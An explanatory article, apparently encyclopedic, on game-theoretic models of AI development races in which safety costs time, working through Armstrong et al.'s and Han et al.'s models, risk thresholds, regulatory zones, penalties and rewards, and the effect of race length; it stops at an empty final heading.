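# Safety as a cost in time in models of AI races

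## What it means for safety to cost time

A race model is a mathematical description of a contest in which several developers try to be the first to reach or release a technology, and each chooses how much care to take. Researchers have applied such models to artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2013, because an AI company or a government may skimp on precautions for fear that a rival will overtake it. Every such model has to make developers give something up to be careful, since a developer that could be safe without giving anything up would face no dilemma. In many of them, a careful developer gives up time by needing more steps to finish, spending months on tests before a release, or progressing at less than full speed.

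The assumption that safety takes time comes from ordinary engineering. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that aligning an advanced AI, which roughly means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of working. How much money the delay costs depends heavily on who else is in the race. A developer with no rival in sight gets its money later, while one with a rival a month behind may lose most of it.

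### How a race model works

A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff for every combination of choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early game about AI that is small enough to work through by hand. Its players are teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability *minus* safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins without a disaster, the payoff depends on how hostile the teams are to each other, and is 0 at the model's highest level of hostility.

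To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two fully hostile teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, the maximum capability is 1, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Since a win is worth 0.5 (the chance that it ends well), this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and every win is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the winning AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. With five teams, the equilibrium safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

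Both teams in the two-team race would be better off at full safety, where each would still win half the time and no win would end badly. But full safety isn't stable, because a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.01 and loses only 0.005. This gap between what each player does and what all of them would prefer is the reason for studying races as games.

### Money, capability and time

There is no clock in that model. The teams pay for safety in capability, and "first" means only "highest score".

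In other models, safety costs money. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and the full cost is subtracted from their payoff. The odds of winning depend only on performance, so a developer with enough money can buy more safety without falling behind its rivals.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the "alignment tax", meaning any extra cost of aligning an AI system, into three kinds. A performance tax means that the aligned model does some task worse than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a freshly trained model into one aligned well enough to release. Jan Leike, who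 then led alignment research at OpenAI, put this at about nine months for GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model. By the time of writing it had fallen to about three months, because the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect that saving to last, since more capable models would at some point need new techniques. He also pointed out that even without competitors, a day of delay loses revenue if customers would have paid for the unaligned model that day.

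*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) drew this distinction before Leike's post, separating performance, cost and date. It gives an example in which only the date matters. Suppose the first AI to pass some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project then loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. Kokotajlo thought the date would hardly matter if AI instead took over economic activity gradually, over decades.

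In practice the categories overlap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, treats safety as a tax on capability and justifies the tax on the grounds that checks and staged deployments slow progress. A delay in the verbal description of a model can thus become a capability penalty in its equations. A reader can tell the two apart by checking whether a date, a speed or a number of rounds enters the payoff. The distinction matters because a late developer can lose in ways that a merely weaker one does not, and vice versa.

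### One payoff with three factors

Where time does enter, a single template covers a good part of the literature:

payoff = discount factor × reward for one's place in the race × probability of no disaster

The economist Gan (2026) gives each AI company a payoff of exactly this form in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Other models leave out one of the factors or add another.

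The discount factor accounts for a payoff being worth more now than later. With a yearly discount rate r, a payoff t years away is worth e^(−rt) times its face value. At r = 10%, a payoff of 100 due in one year is worth 90.5 today.

A developer's reward for its place in the race depends on the first-mover advantage, which is what it gains from being ahead of its rivals rather than merely from being early. A simple measure is the first-mover share m, the fraction of the total reward that goes to whoever releases first. With two developers, m = 0.5 means that order makes no difference, and m close to 1 means that the first to release takes nearly everything. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Early users generate data that improve the model, a company with the best internal models can use them to build the next ones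 faster, and customers who have fitted an AI system into their work find it hard to switch. Gan uses a smoother version in which each month of head start improves a company's odds. In his baseline, three companies that arrive together each have a one-in-three chance of the prize, while a company that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance.

The last factor usually comes from a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of getting through the year without a disaster is e^(−0.12), or about 89%. The chance of disaster is about 11%, slightly below 12%, because the hazard in later months applies only if no disaster has happened earlier. A constant hazard shrinks a future payoff exponentially, just as a discount rate does.

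Of the three factors, a delay always lowers the first, and it lowers the second if a rival gets ahead in the meantime. It is meant to raise the third, but whether it does depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that only advancing the technology is dangerous, so the risk is gone once both firms stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets risk depend on how far capabilities have outrun safety research, so firms that pause when capabilities are too far ahead stay in danger until safety research catches up.

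### A six-month test

Suppose a developer could release a system today, ahead of its only rival, or test it for six months first. The two developers' combined reward is 100, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Waiting six months multiplies the payoff's present value by e^(−0.05), or 0.951. Without a rival, the developer would collect 100 now or the equivalent of 95.1 after the test, so the delay alone reduces the payoff's value by about 5%.

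If the rival releases during those six months, the developer's share falls from m to 1 − m, and the developer still receives that smaller share half a year late.

| First-mover share m | Reward if released now | Reward after the test, rival first | Loss if the rival is certain to get there first | Loss if the chance of that is one in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100 | 95.1 | 5% | 5% |
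| 0.6 | 60 | 38.0 | 37% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 23.8 | 68% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9.5 | 89% | 26% |

(In the "no rival" row nobody can get there first, so only the wait counts.)

These figures leave out disaster, but they show how dangerous the untested system must be to justify the test. Suppose the test removes all risk. Releasing now yields the reward multiplied by one minus the disaster probability, and testing yields the reward multiplied by one minus the loss in the table. Testing is better exactly when the disaster probability exceeds the loss. A developer that puts the risk at 20% would run the test if it had no rival. If it had a one in four chance of losing first place, it would run the test at m = 0.6, narrowly decide against it at m = 0.75 and skip it at m = 0.9. If it was sure to be overtaken, it would skip the test in every row that has a rival. If the test removes only some of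 the risk, the disaster probability must be higher still to justify testing.

The example also assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If it ruins everyone, a developer that tests its own system is still exposed to its rival's untested one, and the rival gets part of the benefit of the testing. Gan puts numbers on this for three companies. In his baseline, a racing company will accept one more month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of hazard. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of those points. Another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the contest for first place accounts for the remaining 7.5. Gan did not measure that last number, but chose the strength of the contest so that his companies would put half of their computing into capability research, the share he had assumed for a race.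 The calculation does show that, given his other assumptions, discounting and shared risk are much too weak to produce a race that fast on their own.

### Rounds, dates and speeds

Modellers have written the delay itself in several forms, and the choice affects which of the three factors they can study.

The oldest of these forms in the AI literature discussed here measures time in rounds. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a safe developer needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs W/s, where s is the speed ratio. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, that is 100 rounds against 67. Safe developers also pay a small cost in money. The model has no discount rate, but the length of the race matters because a longer race spreads the final prize over more rounds, which makes the revenue earned along the way relatively more important. Han and colleagues calculate which strategies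 spread in a population where developers tend to copy whoever does better, rather than solving for a Nash equilibrium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies how language models play such races, still uses rounds. A safe move adds 1.0 to a company's progress, an unsafe move adds 1.5, and the company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Since any lead is enough to win, a single unsafe round beats a rival that always plays safe.

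In a second group of models, each developer picks a release date. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) calculates a firm's payoff by multiplying a discount factor, product quality and market share. Quality improves with development time, so even a firm that cares nothing for safety has some reason to wait. The payoff has no survival factor because the harm from a premature release falls on society. Choi and colleagues reduce the choice to two periods, so a firm can either release now or test and decide later. Firms in their model can also learn from a rival's early release whether the technology is safe, an advantage of waiting that the table above leaves out.

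In the remaining form, each company chooses a speed from a continuous range. Gan's companies each fix the share of their computing that goes to capability research, and the arrival date follows from that share. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens an 18-month development period only to 22.1 months, because the stock of computing keeps growing and the slower company has more of it when it reaches each later stage. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a full pause to a full race, and each can see the other's progress. A firm can therefore slow down on the condition that its rival does too, and speed up again if the rival does not, which is impossible in a model where everyone picks a date or a speed only once.

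## The repeated-round race in which safe developers move more slowly

The round-based form is the easiest of these to solve by hand, and several later papers build on the version that Han and colleagues posted in 2019 and published a year later. Two developers compete to dominate some area of AI by completing W steps. A developer completes one step in a safe round and s steps in an unsafe round. The numbers below again use W = 100 and s = 1.5.

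Each round, the market pays a benefit b, which the developers divide in proportion to their speeds. Safe development costs c per round. The winner takes the final prize B, and developers that finish together split it equally. The paper uses b = 4, c = 1 and B = 10,000.

Unsafe development carries two risks. In any round, others may discover the carelessness, with probability q, and the developer then earns nothing from the market that round because nobody uses its product. A disaster may also destroy everything the careless developer has earned. The chance of this is the disaster probability p for a developer that is unsafe in every round, and half of p for one that is unsafe in half the rounds.

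### Payoffs in one round

These assumptions fix what a developer earns in a single round, before anyone wins the prize:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − q) × b/(s + 1) + q × b − c |
| **Developer is unsafe** | (1 − q) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²) × b/2 |

Two safe developers split the market, and both pay for their precautions. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, their speeds are 1 and s, so the safe one gets 1/(s + 1) of the market, or all of it if others discover its rival's carelessness. When two unsafe developers meet, each earns nothing if it is caught. If it escapes detection, it gets half the market when its rival also escapes and all of it when its rival is caught, so its expected earnings are (1 − q²) × b/2.

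With the paper's numbers and no detection, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 2.4 and 2. Unsafe development earns more against either rival. At q = 0.5, the safe developer earns 1 and 1.8, while the unsafe one earns 1.2 and 1.5, so safe development is now the better reply to an unsafe rival. Good monitoring could do a lot to encourage safety if the game consisted only of such rounds, but the final prize changes that.

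### Payoffs over a whole race

Han and colleagues allow three strategies. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it is safe in the first round and afterwards copies what its rival did in the round before. (Two later studies, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which had people play a version of the game, and *Humans Are More Diverse*, add a fourth strategy that opens unsafe and then copies.)

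Each developer's payoff for the race is its total payoff divided by the number of rounds the race lasts, and this averaging affects some of the results below. In the following table, SS, SU, US and UU stand for the four one-round payoffs, with the developer's own choice first.

| | Against always safe | Against always unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
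| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p) × (sB/W + US) | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p) × (sB/W + (s/W) × [US + (W/s − 1) × UU]) |
| **Conditionally safe** | B/(2W) + SS | (s/W) × [SU + (W/s − 1) × UU] | B/(2W) + SS |

The long expressions in the last column and the last row describe a race with one round of safe against unsafe, followed by W/s − 1 rounds in which both are unsafe. With the authors' numbers and no detection, the table becomes:

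| | Against always safe | Against always unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| **Always unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) | 152 × (1 − p) |
| **Conditionally safe** | 51 | 2 | 51 |

Two safe developers share 10,000 over 100 rounds, which gives each of them 50 a round, and the market adds 1. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one collects the whole 10,000 in 66.7 rounds, or 150 a round. Two unsafe developers get 75 each a round. Market revenue is tiny compared with the prize in all these cases, because the race is short, meaning that the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than b. In a very long race the conclusions change. Detection has little effect in a short race for the same reason. Even if others discovered the carelessness in every round, an unsafe developer facing a safe one would lose only 2.4 of its 152.4 a round,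 because it would lose customers but would still move as fast and keep the prize.

The payoff to a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival looks odd because it has no factor of (1 − p), even though the developer is itself unsafe from the second round on. A later paper by the same team ties the disaster to carelessness by the winner, which would explain the missing factor, since this developer loses the race. In a short race, the payoff is too small to matter.

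### How a strategy spreads

The authors use a four-step procedure to find out which strategy spreads by imitation in a population of, say, 100 developers, each of which races against the others.

A developer compares its average payoff with that of another developer, chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the paper's figures, a developer copies an equally successful one 50% of the time, one that earns 10 more 73% of the time, and one that earns 30 more 95% of the time. The probability stays above zero even when the other earns less, so developers sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake.

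Now and then a developer also switches at random to a new strategy, which biologists would call a mutant. In the model, this happens so rarely that the population has always settled on one strategy before the next mutant appears, so no more than two strategies ever compete at once.

The third step is to calculate the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy ends up taking over the whole population. Write D₁ for the mutant strategy's payoff advantage when one developer uses it, D₂ for its advantage when two do, and so on. In a population of Z developers the probability is

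1 / (1 + e^(−βD₁) + e^(−β(D₁ + D₂)) + … + e^(−β(D₁ + … + D₍Z−1₎))).

If the new strategy is neither better nor worse than the old one, every term equals 1 and the probability is 1/Z, or 1% in a population of 100.

When p = 0.6 and there is no detection, a lone unsafe developer among 99 safe ones earns 152.4 × 0.4, or 61, while the safe ones average 50.5. The unsafe developer's advantage grows as others copy it, and the formula gives its strategy a 65% chance of spreading to the whole population. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones earns 0.6 while they earn 31, and its strategy has practically no chance of taking over.

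Finally, each uniform population (all safe, all unsafe, all conditionally safe) is treated as a state, and the fixation probabilities are used to calculate how often the population moves between states. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. At p = 0.6 the population is unsafe almost all the time, although each developer earns 30.8 when all are unsafe and would earn 51 if all were safe.

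For two strategies there is a shortcut. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if

(A's payoff against A) + (A's payoff against B) > (B's payoff against A) + (B's payoff against B),

or, put differently, if A earns more than B against opponents who are half A and half B. A takeover passes through every mixture from one mutant to 99, and its chances depend on the advantage added up over all of them. The average mixture is half and half. In a large population, a risk-dominant strategy is more likely to invade the other than the other way round, however strong imitation is.

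### The two thresholds

Two questions now have short answers. One is whether developers would be better off if all of them were safe or if all were unsafe. All-safe is better when

B/(2W) + SS > (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + UU).

In a short race SS and UU are negligible. Without them B/(2W) cancels, leaving 1 > (1 − p) × s, or

**p > 1 − 1/s.**

At s = 1.5 this is 0.33. Two unsafe developers still split the prize evenly, but they get it in two thirds of the time, so per round they earn 1.5 times as much, and a one in three chance of losing everything exactly offsets that. (The full expression with the authors' numbers gives 0.34, so dropping the market revenue does little harm.)

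The other question is which strategy spreads. Always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe when

B/(2W) + SS + SU > (1 − p) × (sB/W + US + sB/(2W) + UU).

Without the market terms this becomes 1 > (1 − p) × 3s, or

**p > 1 − 1/(3s).**

At s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.78. The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. This is three times the total for a safe developer, who wins half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Han and colleagues get the same threshold for conditionally safe developers.

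The speed ratio moves the thresholds like this:

| Speed ratio s | All-safe pays better above p = | Safe play spreads above p = | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The gap between what developers do and what would benefit them most is 2/(3s), so it is widest when precautions take hardly any extra time. If unsafe development is only 1% faster, developers lose almost nothing by all being safe, but a developer that is safe alone still loses the entire prize. Nearly all of the pressure in this model comes from the rule that any lead, however small, wins everything, and very little comes from the delay itself. Speeding up safety work therefore removes the problem only if it makes safe development at least as fast as unsafe development.

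### Three zones, and regulation in one of them

The thresholds divide all combinations of speed and risk into three zones. In the compliance zone, where the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe play gives developers a higher collective payoff and spreads without outside help. In the innovation zone, where the risk is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe play does both. In the dilemma zone between them, all developers would get higher payoffs if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe.

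Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe development only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, developers already do what a rule would require, and in the innovation zone, a rule would force them into a strategy that earns less. In the paper's simulations with s = 1.5, unsafe developers take over at p = 0.6, which is in the dilemma zone, while safe and conditionally safe developers take over at p = 0.9.

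The case for leaving the innovation zone unregulated is much weaker than it looks, because "social welfare" in this model is the developers' average payoff and excludes harm to anyone else. At s = 1.5 the zone includes technologies with a 30% chance of disaster, and at s = 5 it includes some with a 75% chance. Suppose that a disaster wipes out both developers' gains and also causes people outside the race a loss of h times the prize. By the same derivation, the lower threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5 and h = 10, welfare is higher when everyone plays safe once the chance of disaster, p, exceeds 0.03, rather than 0.33. The developers' incentives have not changed, so safe play still spreads only above p = 0.78. The zone that needs regulation therefore runs from 0.03 to 0.78, which is most of the range.

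Even in the compliance zone, an industry that starts out unsafe could stay unsafe for many races. At p = 0.9, a developer surrounded by unsafe rivals still does better by being unsafe (7.7 against 0.6), and safety becomes the better choice only once about 17 of the 100 developers are safe. By the fixation formula, a single always-safe developer in an unsafe population has roughly one chance in 6,600 of converting everyone. Safe play wins in the long run because an unsafe mutant has a far lower chance of taking over a safe population, but the stationary distribution doesn't show how long the population takes to reach it.

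Han and colleagues note that their model fixes W, the number of steps in the race, whereas repeated discoveries of unsafe work might lengthen the race, for instance by reducing trust in the technology. If unsafe work multiplied the number of steps by more than s, unsafe development would no longer be faster.

### Why copying the rival does not help

Conditional cooperation does not move the threshold in a short race, although it is the standard solution to this kind of dilemma in many repeated games. In those games, a player who cheats gains once, but the other player then stops cooperating, which leaves the cheat worse off in every later round. In the short race, the unsafe developer has taken 1.5 steps after one round and the conditionally safe developer has taken 1. Both then advance 1.5 steps a round, so the unsafe developer keeps its half-step lead, finishes a third of a round earlier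 and takes the whole prize. It loses only a little market revenue when the other developer retaliates.

This result depends heavily on how the model treats a close finish. If developers who finish this close together split the prize, a conditionally safe developer and an unsafe one would earn about the same against each other as two unsafe ones do. Their payoffs against each other then cancel in the test for risk dominance, leaving 50 > (1 − p) × 75, which holds when p is above the lower threshold of 0.33. Conditional safety would therefore spread throughout the dilemma zone. Whether matching a rival's pace can deter carelessness thus depends on whether customers or governments would care about a lead of days.

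### More developers and shared disasters

With N developers in each race, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, and the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Unsafe developers split the prize equally, while a safe developer wins a share (1/N) only if everyone in the race is safe. At s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.78 with two developers, 0.88 with three, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to deny the safe developers any share of the prize, so the compliance zone almost disappears in a race with many entrants.

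Han and colleagues also let a disaster take some or all of the safe rival's earnings. In a short race, this does not change either threshold, because a safe developer that has lost the race has only its market revenue of 0.6 a round left to lose, so sharing the disaster hardly changes its payoff. This version still does not count the disaster's effect on anyone outside the race.

### Unequal developers

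So far, every developer has been equally likely to meet any other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places developers on networks, where each one races against and imitates only its neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results are almost the same. On scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many, unsafe development becomes much rarer across most of the dilemma zone but does not disappear.

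The hubs turn safe first, plausibly because a hub's neighbours tend to copy it, so it ends up racing against developers that share its strategy. At p = 0.5, the payoff per round in such a race is 51 for a safe hub and about 38 for an unsafe one. Cimpeanu and colleagues then fix some developers as permanently safe, starting with the best connected. At p = 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduces unsafe development in the rest of the network. At p = 0.1, in the innovation zone, the same intervention slows the other developers much less. A regulator unsure of the risk could therefore concentrate on a few central companies.

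The finding depends on how a developer's success is calculated. In the main simulations it is the sum of the developer's payoffs from all its races, so a hub with 50 rivals can earn far more than a developer with two, and others copy the hub as a result. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total by its number of neighbours, the protective effect largely disappears and the results resemble those on a grid. The effect therefore requires that well-connected companies really are more successful and that others imitate them for it.

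### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models developers that can change a rival's speed in response to what it does. A punishing developer is always safe, but if its rival is unsafe, it slows the rival down from the next round on, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it. This also slows the punisher somewhat.

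If both lose one step a round, the unsafe rival drops from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the punisher stops completely. The rival still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 a round to it rather than 150. Safe play with punishment then gains the advantage over unsafe play at p = 0.60 instead of 0.78. If both lose 1.5 steps or more, nobody ever finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33. A penalty can thus work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. The authors contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment helps only if the punisher loses little by it.

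Penalties can also lead to what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A developer that can greatly slow its rival while losing little itself wins the race, and its strategy spreads even where the risk is low and all developers would earn more by being unsafe.

A rewarding developer instead gives speed to a rival that has been safe, and again loses some of its own. Its threshold against unsafe developers is 1 − (1 + gain − loss)/(3s), so rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. With a gain of 3, a loss of 1.5 and s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.44. But always-safe developers accept the help without giving any, so they do better than the rewarders and soon replace them. Rewarders are mainly an intermediate stage through which an unsafe population becomes a safe one.

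In the dilemma zone, penalties generally reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except where rewards are both expensive and very effective. In the innovation zone, rewards do no harm. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and penalties once there is good reason to think the risk is high. That advice depends on a narrow measure of welfare that leaves out harm to outsiders. If disasters do hurt outsiders, over-regulation is a smaller worry and penalties look better at lower levels of risk.

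A regulator also has to know which zone it is in, but data on the risk and on the gain from cutting corners are usually missing early in a technology's development, as Han (2023) notes in *Evolutionary game theory*. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) offers a way to regulate short races without these data. Developers may race on their own terms or sign a binding agreement to be safe, and only those that break a signed agreement face sanctions. The paper reports socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario it considers, without anyone having to measure p or s. Somebody must still be able to detect when a signatory breaks the agreement, and the sanction must cost the violator more than a little market revenue.

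## How the length of the race changes the cost of going slowly

In the 100-step race, two safe developers each collect an average of 50 a round from the prize and 1 from customers. If the race takes a million steps, each developer's share of the prize falls to 0.005 a round, while income from customers stays at 1. Which source matters more depends on how the prize per round, B/W, compares with the round benefit, b. Han and colleagues treat a race as short when B/W is far larger than b, and as long when it is far smaller. With their numbers, the two are equal at W = 2,500, where the market pays out 10,000 over the whole race (2,500 rounds of 4), the same amount as the prize.

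The "length" of a race in this sense therefore depends little on calendar time. Ten times as much market revenue has the same effect on the thresholds as ten times as many steps, as long as the cost of precautions grows with revenue. A company that already sells a great deal is in a longer race than a start-up with no customers, even if both expect to finish on the same day.

### The thresholds at different lengths

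The short-race thresholds left out market revenue. With revenue included, developers earn more if all of them are safe when

p > 1 − (B/(2W) + SS) / (sB/(2W) + UU),

and always safe spreads against always unsafe when

p > 1 − (B/(2W) + SS + SU) / (3sB/(2W) + US + UU).

The table keeps the earlier numbers without detection (SS = 1, SU = 0.6, US = 2.4 and UU = 2) and changes only W.

| Steps W | Prize per round B/W | All-safe pays better above p = | Always safe spreads above p = |
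|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

At W = 10,000, for instance, two safe players each earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while two unsafe players each earn (0.75 + 2) × (1 − p), which is less than 1.5 once p exceeds about 0.45.

The range in which developers are less careful than would be best for them shrinks from 0.44 to 0.14 as the race gets longer, because a safe developer that loses the race no longer loses nearly everything. But the threshold in the third column also rises, which makes all-safe harder to justify. In a very long race that threshold is 1 − SS/UU, which equals 2c/b, or 0.5, and no longer depends on the speed ratio. Two unsafe developers split the market evenly however fast they go, so being careless saves them only the safety cost c, which is a cost in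 money rather than time.

In a long race, unlike a short one, this threshold also depends on the number of developers. The market is fixed and every entrant pays for its own precautions, so with N developers the threshold is Nc/b. With three developers, it is 0.75. With four, precautions use up the entire market revenue, so all-safe is never better.

In a long race, speed (s) does not affect the all-safe threshold, but it does affect the threshold at which always safe spreads, because a faster developer takes more of each round's market. The second threshold is about 0.50 when s is barely above 1 and 0.80 at s = 3. Han and colleagues write that speed does not influence the zones in a long race, but their own formula for the second threshold contains s.

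### Averages and totals

Much of the short-race result comes from dividing each developer's payoff by the number of rounds. Two unsafe developers each get a total of 5,000 from the prize, the same as two safe ones.

If developers compare totals instead, and market revenue is small enough to ignore, all-safe is better when

B/2 > (1 − p) × B/2,

which is true at any p above zero. Always safe spreads when

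B/2 > (1 − p) × (B + B/2),

or p > 2/3. The speed ratio drops out of both conditions. Being faster still decides who wins, but how much faster makes no difference. (With revenue included, the thresholds at W = 100 are 0.006 and 0.66.)

The short-race innovation zone, where Han and colleagues advise against regulation, therefore exists almost entirely because payoffs are averaged over rounds. At s = 1.5, it covers every risk up to about one in three if payoffs are per round, and practically none if they are totals. Averaging makes sense for developers that go straight from one race into another of the same kind, since finishing early lets them compete for the next prize sooner. For a single contest over lasting dominance, averaging needs some other reason to value early payoffs so much more, such as a steep discount rate.

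When payoffs are counted as totals, speed is a drawback in a long race, because an unsafe pair finishes after W/s rounds and then stops collecting revenue. At W = 1,000,000, all-safe is therefore better above p = 0.25 rather than 0.50. Treating this as a finding about AI would be odd, because a company that wins a market normally keeps selling to it.

### Can a long race make developers too careful?

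Han and colleagues report that in long races the dilemma can reverse, with developers staying safe at levels of risk where all of them would earn more by being unsafe. The paper recommends encouraging risk-taking there, for example by monitoring less. The table above doesn't show this reversal. At every length, the always-safe strategy spreads only where developers earn more when all of them are safe. The reversal must therefore come from either the conditionally safe strategy or detection, which the table leaves out.

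A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one in a million-step race is safe for one round and unsafe for the other 666,666. It therefore earns about 2 a round, like its rival, and the factor (1 − p) missing from its payoff in the January 2020 preprint now matters. Without that factor, conditional safety is risk-dominant when

1 + 2 > (1 − p) × (2 + 2),

or p > 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.50 it spreads even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe, which is the reported excess of caution. If the conditionally safe developer runs the same risk as its rival, the condition becomes

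1 + 2 × (1 − p) > (1 − p) × (2 + 2),

or p > 0.50. That is also the point at which all-safe starts to pay better, so the excess disappears.

The preprint's description supports the second version, since it ties a developer's risk to how often that developer is unsafe. The omission would be right if only winners could suffer a disaster, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. But in a million-step race, that rule would exempt a developer from disaster for finishing a third of a round late, even if it had been unsafe in every round but one.

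Han and colleagues' supplement reaches the corrected threshold by assuming that a disaster also destroys all of the rival's earnings. The conditionally safe developer's payoff is then multiplied by (1 − p), and its threshold equals the all-safe threshold. Han and colleagues interpret this as shared risk making room for more beneficial innovation. Sharing the losses also raises the threshold for always safe from 0.64 to 0.74, because a safe developer in a long race has revenue to lose, and its precautions do not protect that revenue from a disaster caused by a careless rival.

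Detection is a better basis for the claim. The next table keeps W at 1,000,000 and varies q, the chance of detection in each round.

| Detection q | All-safe pays better above p = | Always safe spreads above p = | Conditionally safe spreads above p =, as in the preprint | The same, with the disaster risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
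| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any p | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | any p | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Once q exceeds about 0.18, always safe spreads even at risks where developers would earn more if all were unsafe, and it does so without any conditional player. Cimpeanu and colleagues, whose developers are either always safe or always unsafe, show the same range of risks at q = 0.6. The range exists because customers who leave an unsafe developer go to its rival. At q = 0.5, this already makes safety the better reply to an unsafe rival. But two unsafe developers lose the market only when both are caught at once, which at that q happens a quarter of the time. At p = 0.1 they therefore earn 1.35 each, while two safe developers earn 1 each. Above q = 0.71, all-safe is better whatever the risk.

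The finding therefore holds for middling to high detection and low risk, but it depends on three further assumptions. The first is that safety is expensive, with a cost of 1 that is half of what each developer in a safe pair takes from the market. At a cost of 0.25, all-safe earns more than all-unsafe above p = 0.125 even without detection, so developers can be too careful only below that. The second is that customers forget quickly. Han and colleagues consider a developer that loses its revenue in all later rounds once it is caught, and find that a long race then behaves as if detection were certain. Even with a 1% chance of detection per round, almost every unsafe developer is caught within 1,000 rounds, so all-safe is better at every p and developers cannot be too careful. The third is that welfare includes only the developers' own earnings. If outsiders lose ten times as much in a disaster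 as the careless developers do, the threshold for a long race without detection falls from 0.50 to about 0.05.

The advice to monitor less in long races is therefore much less certain than the arithmetic behind it. It applies when a technology's risk is low, its precautions are expensive, and its failures hurt hardly anyone but the developers. A regulator would have to know all of this beforehand.

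### An uncertain finish

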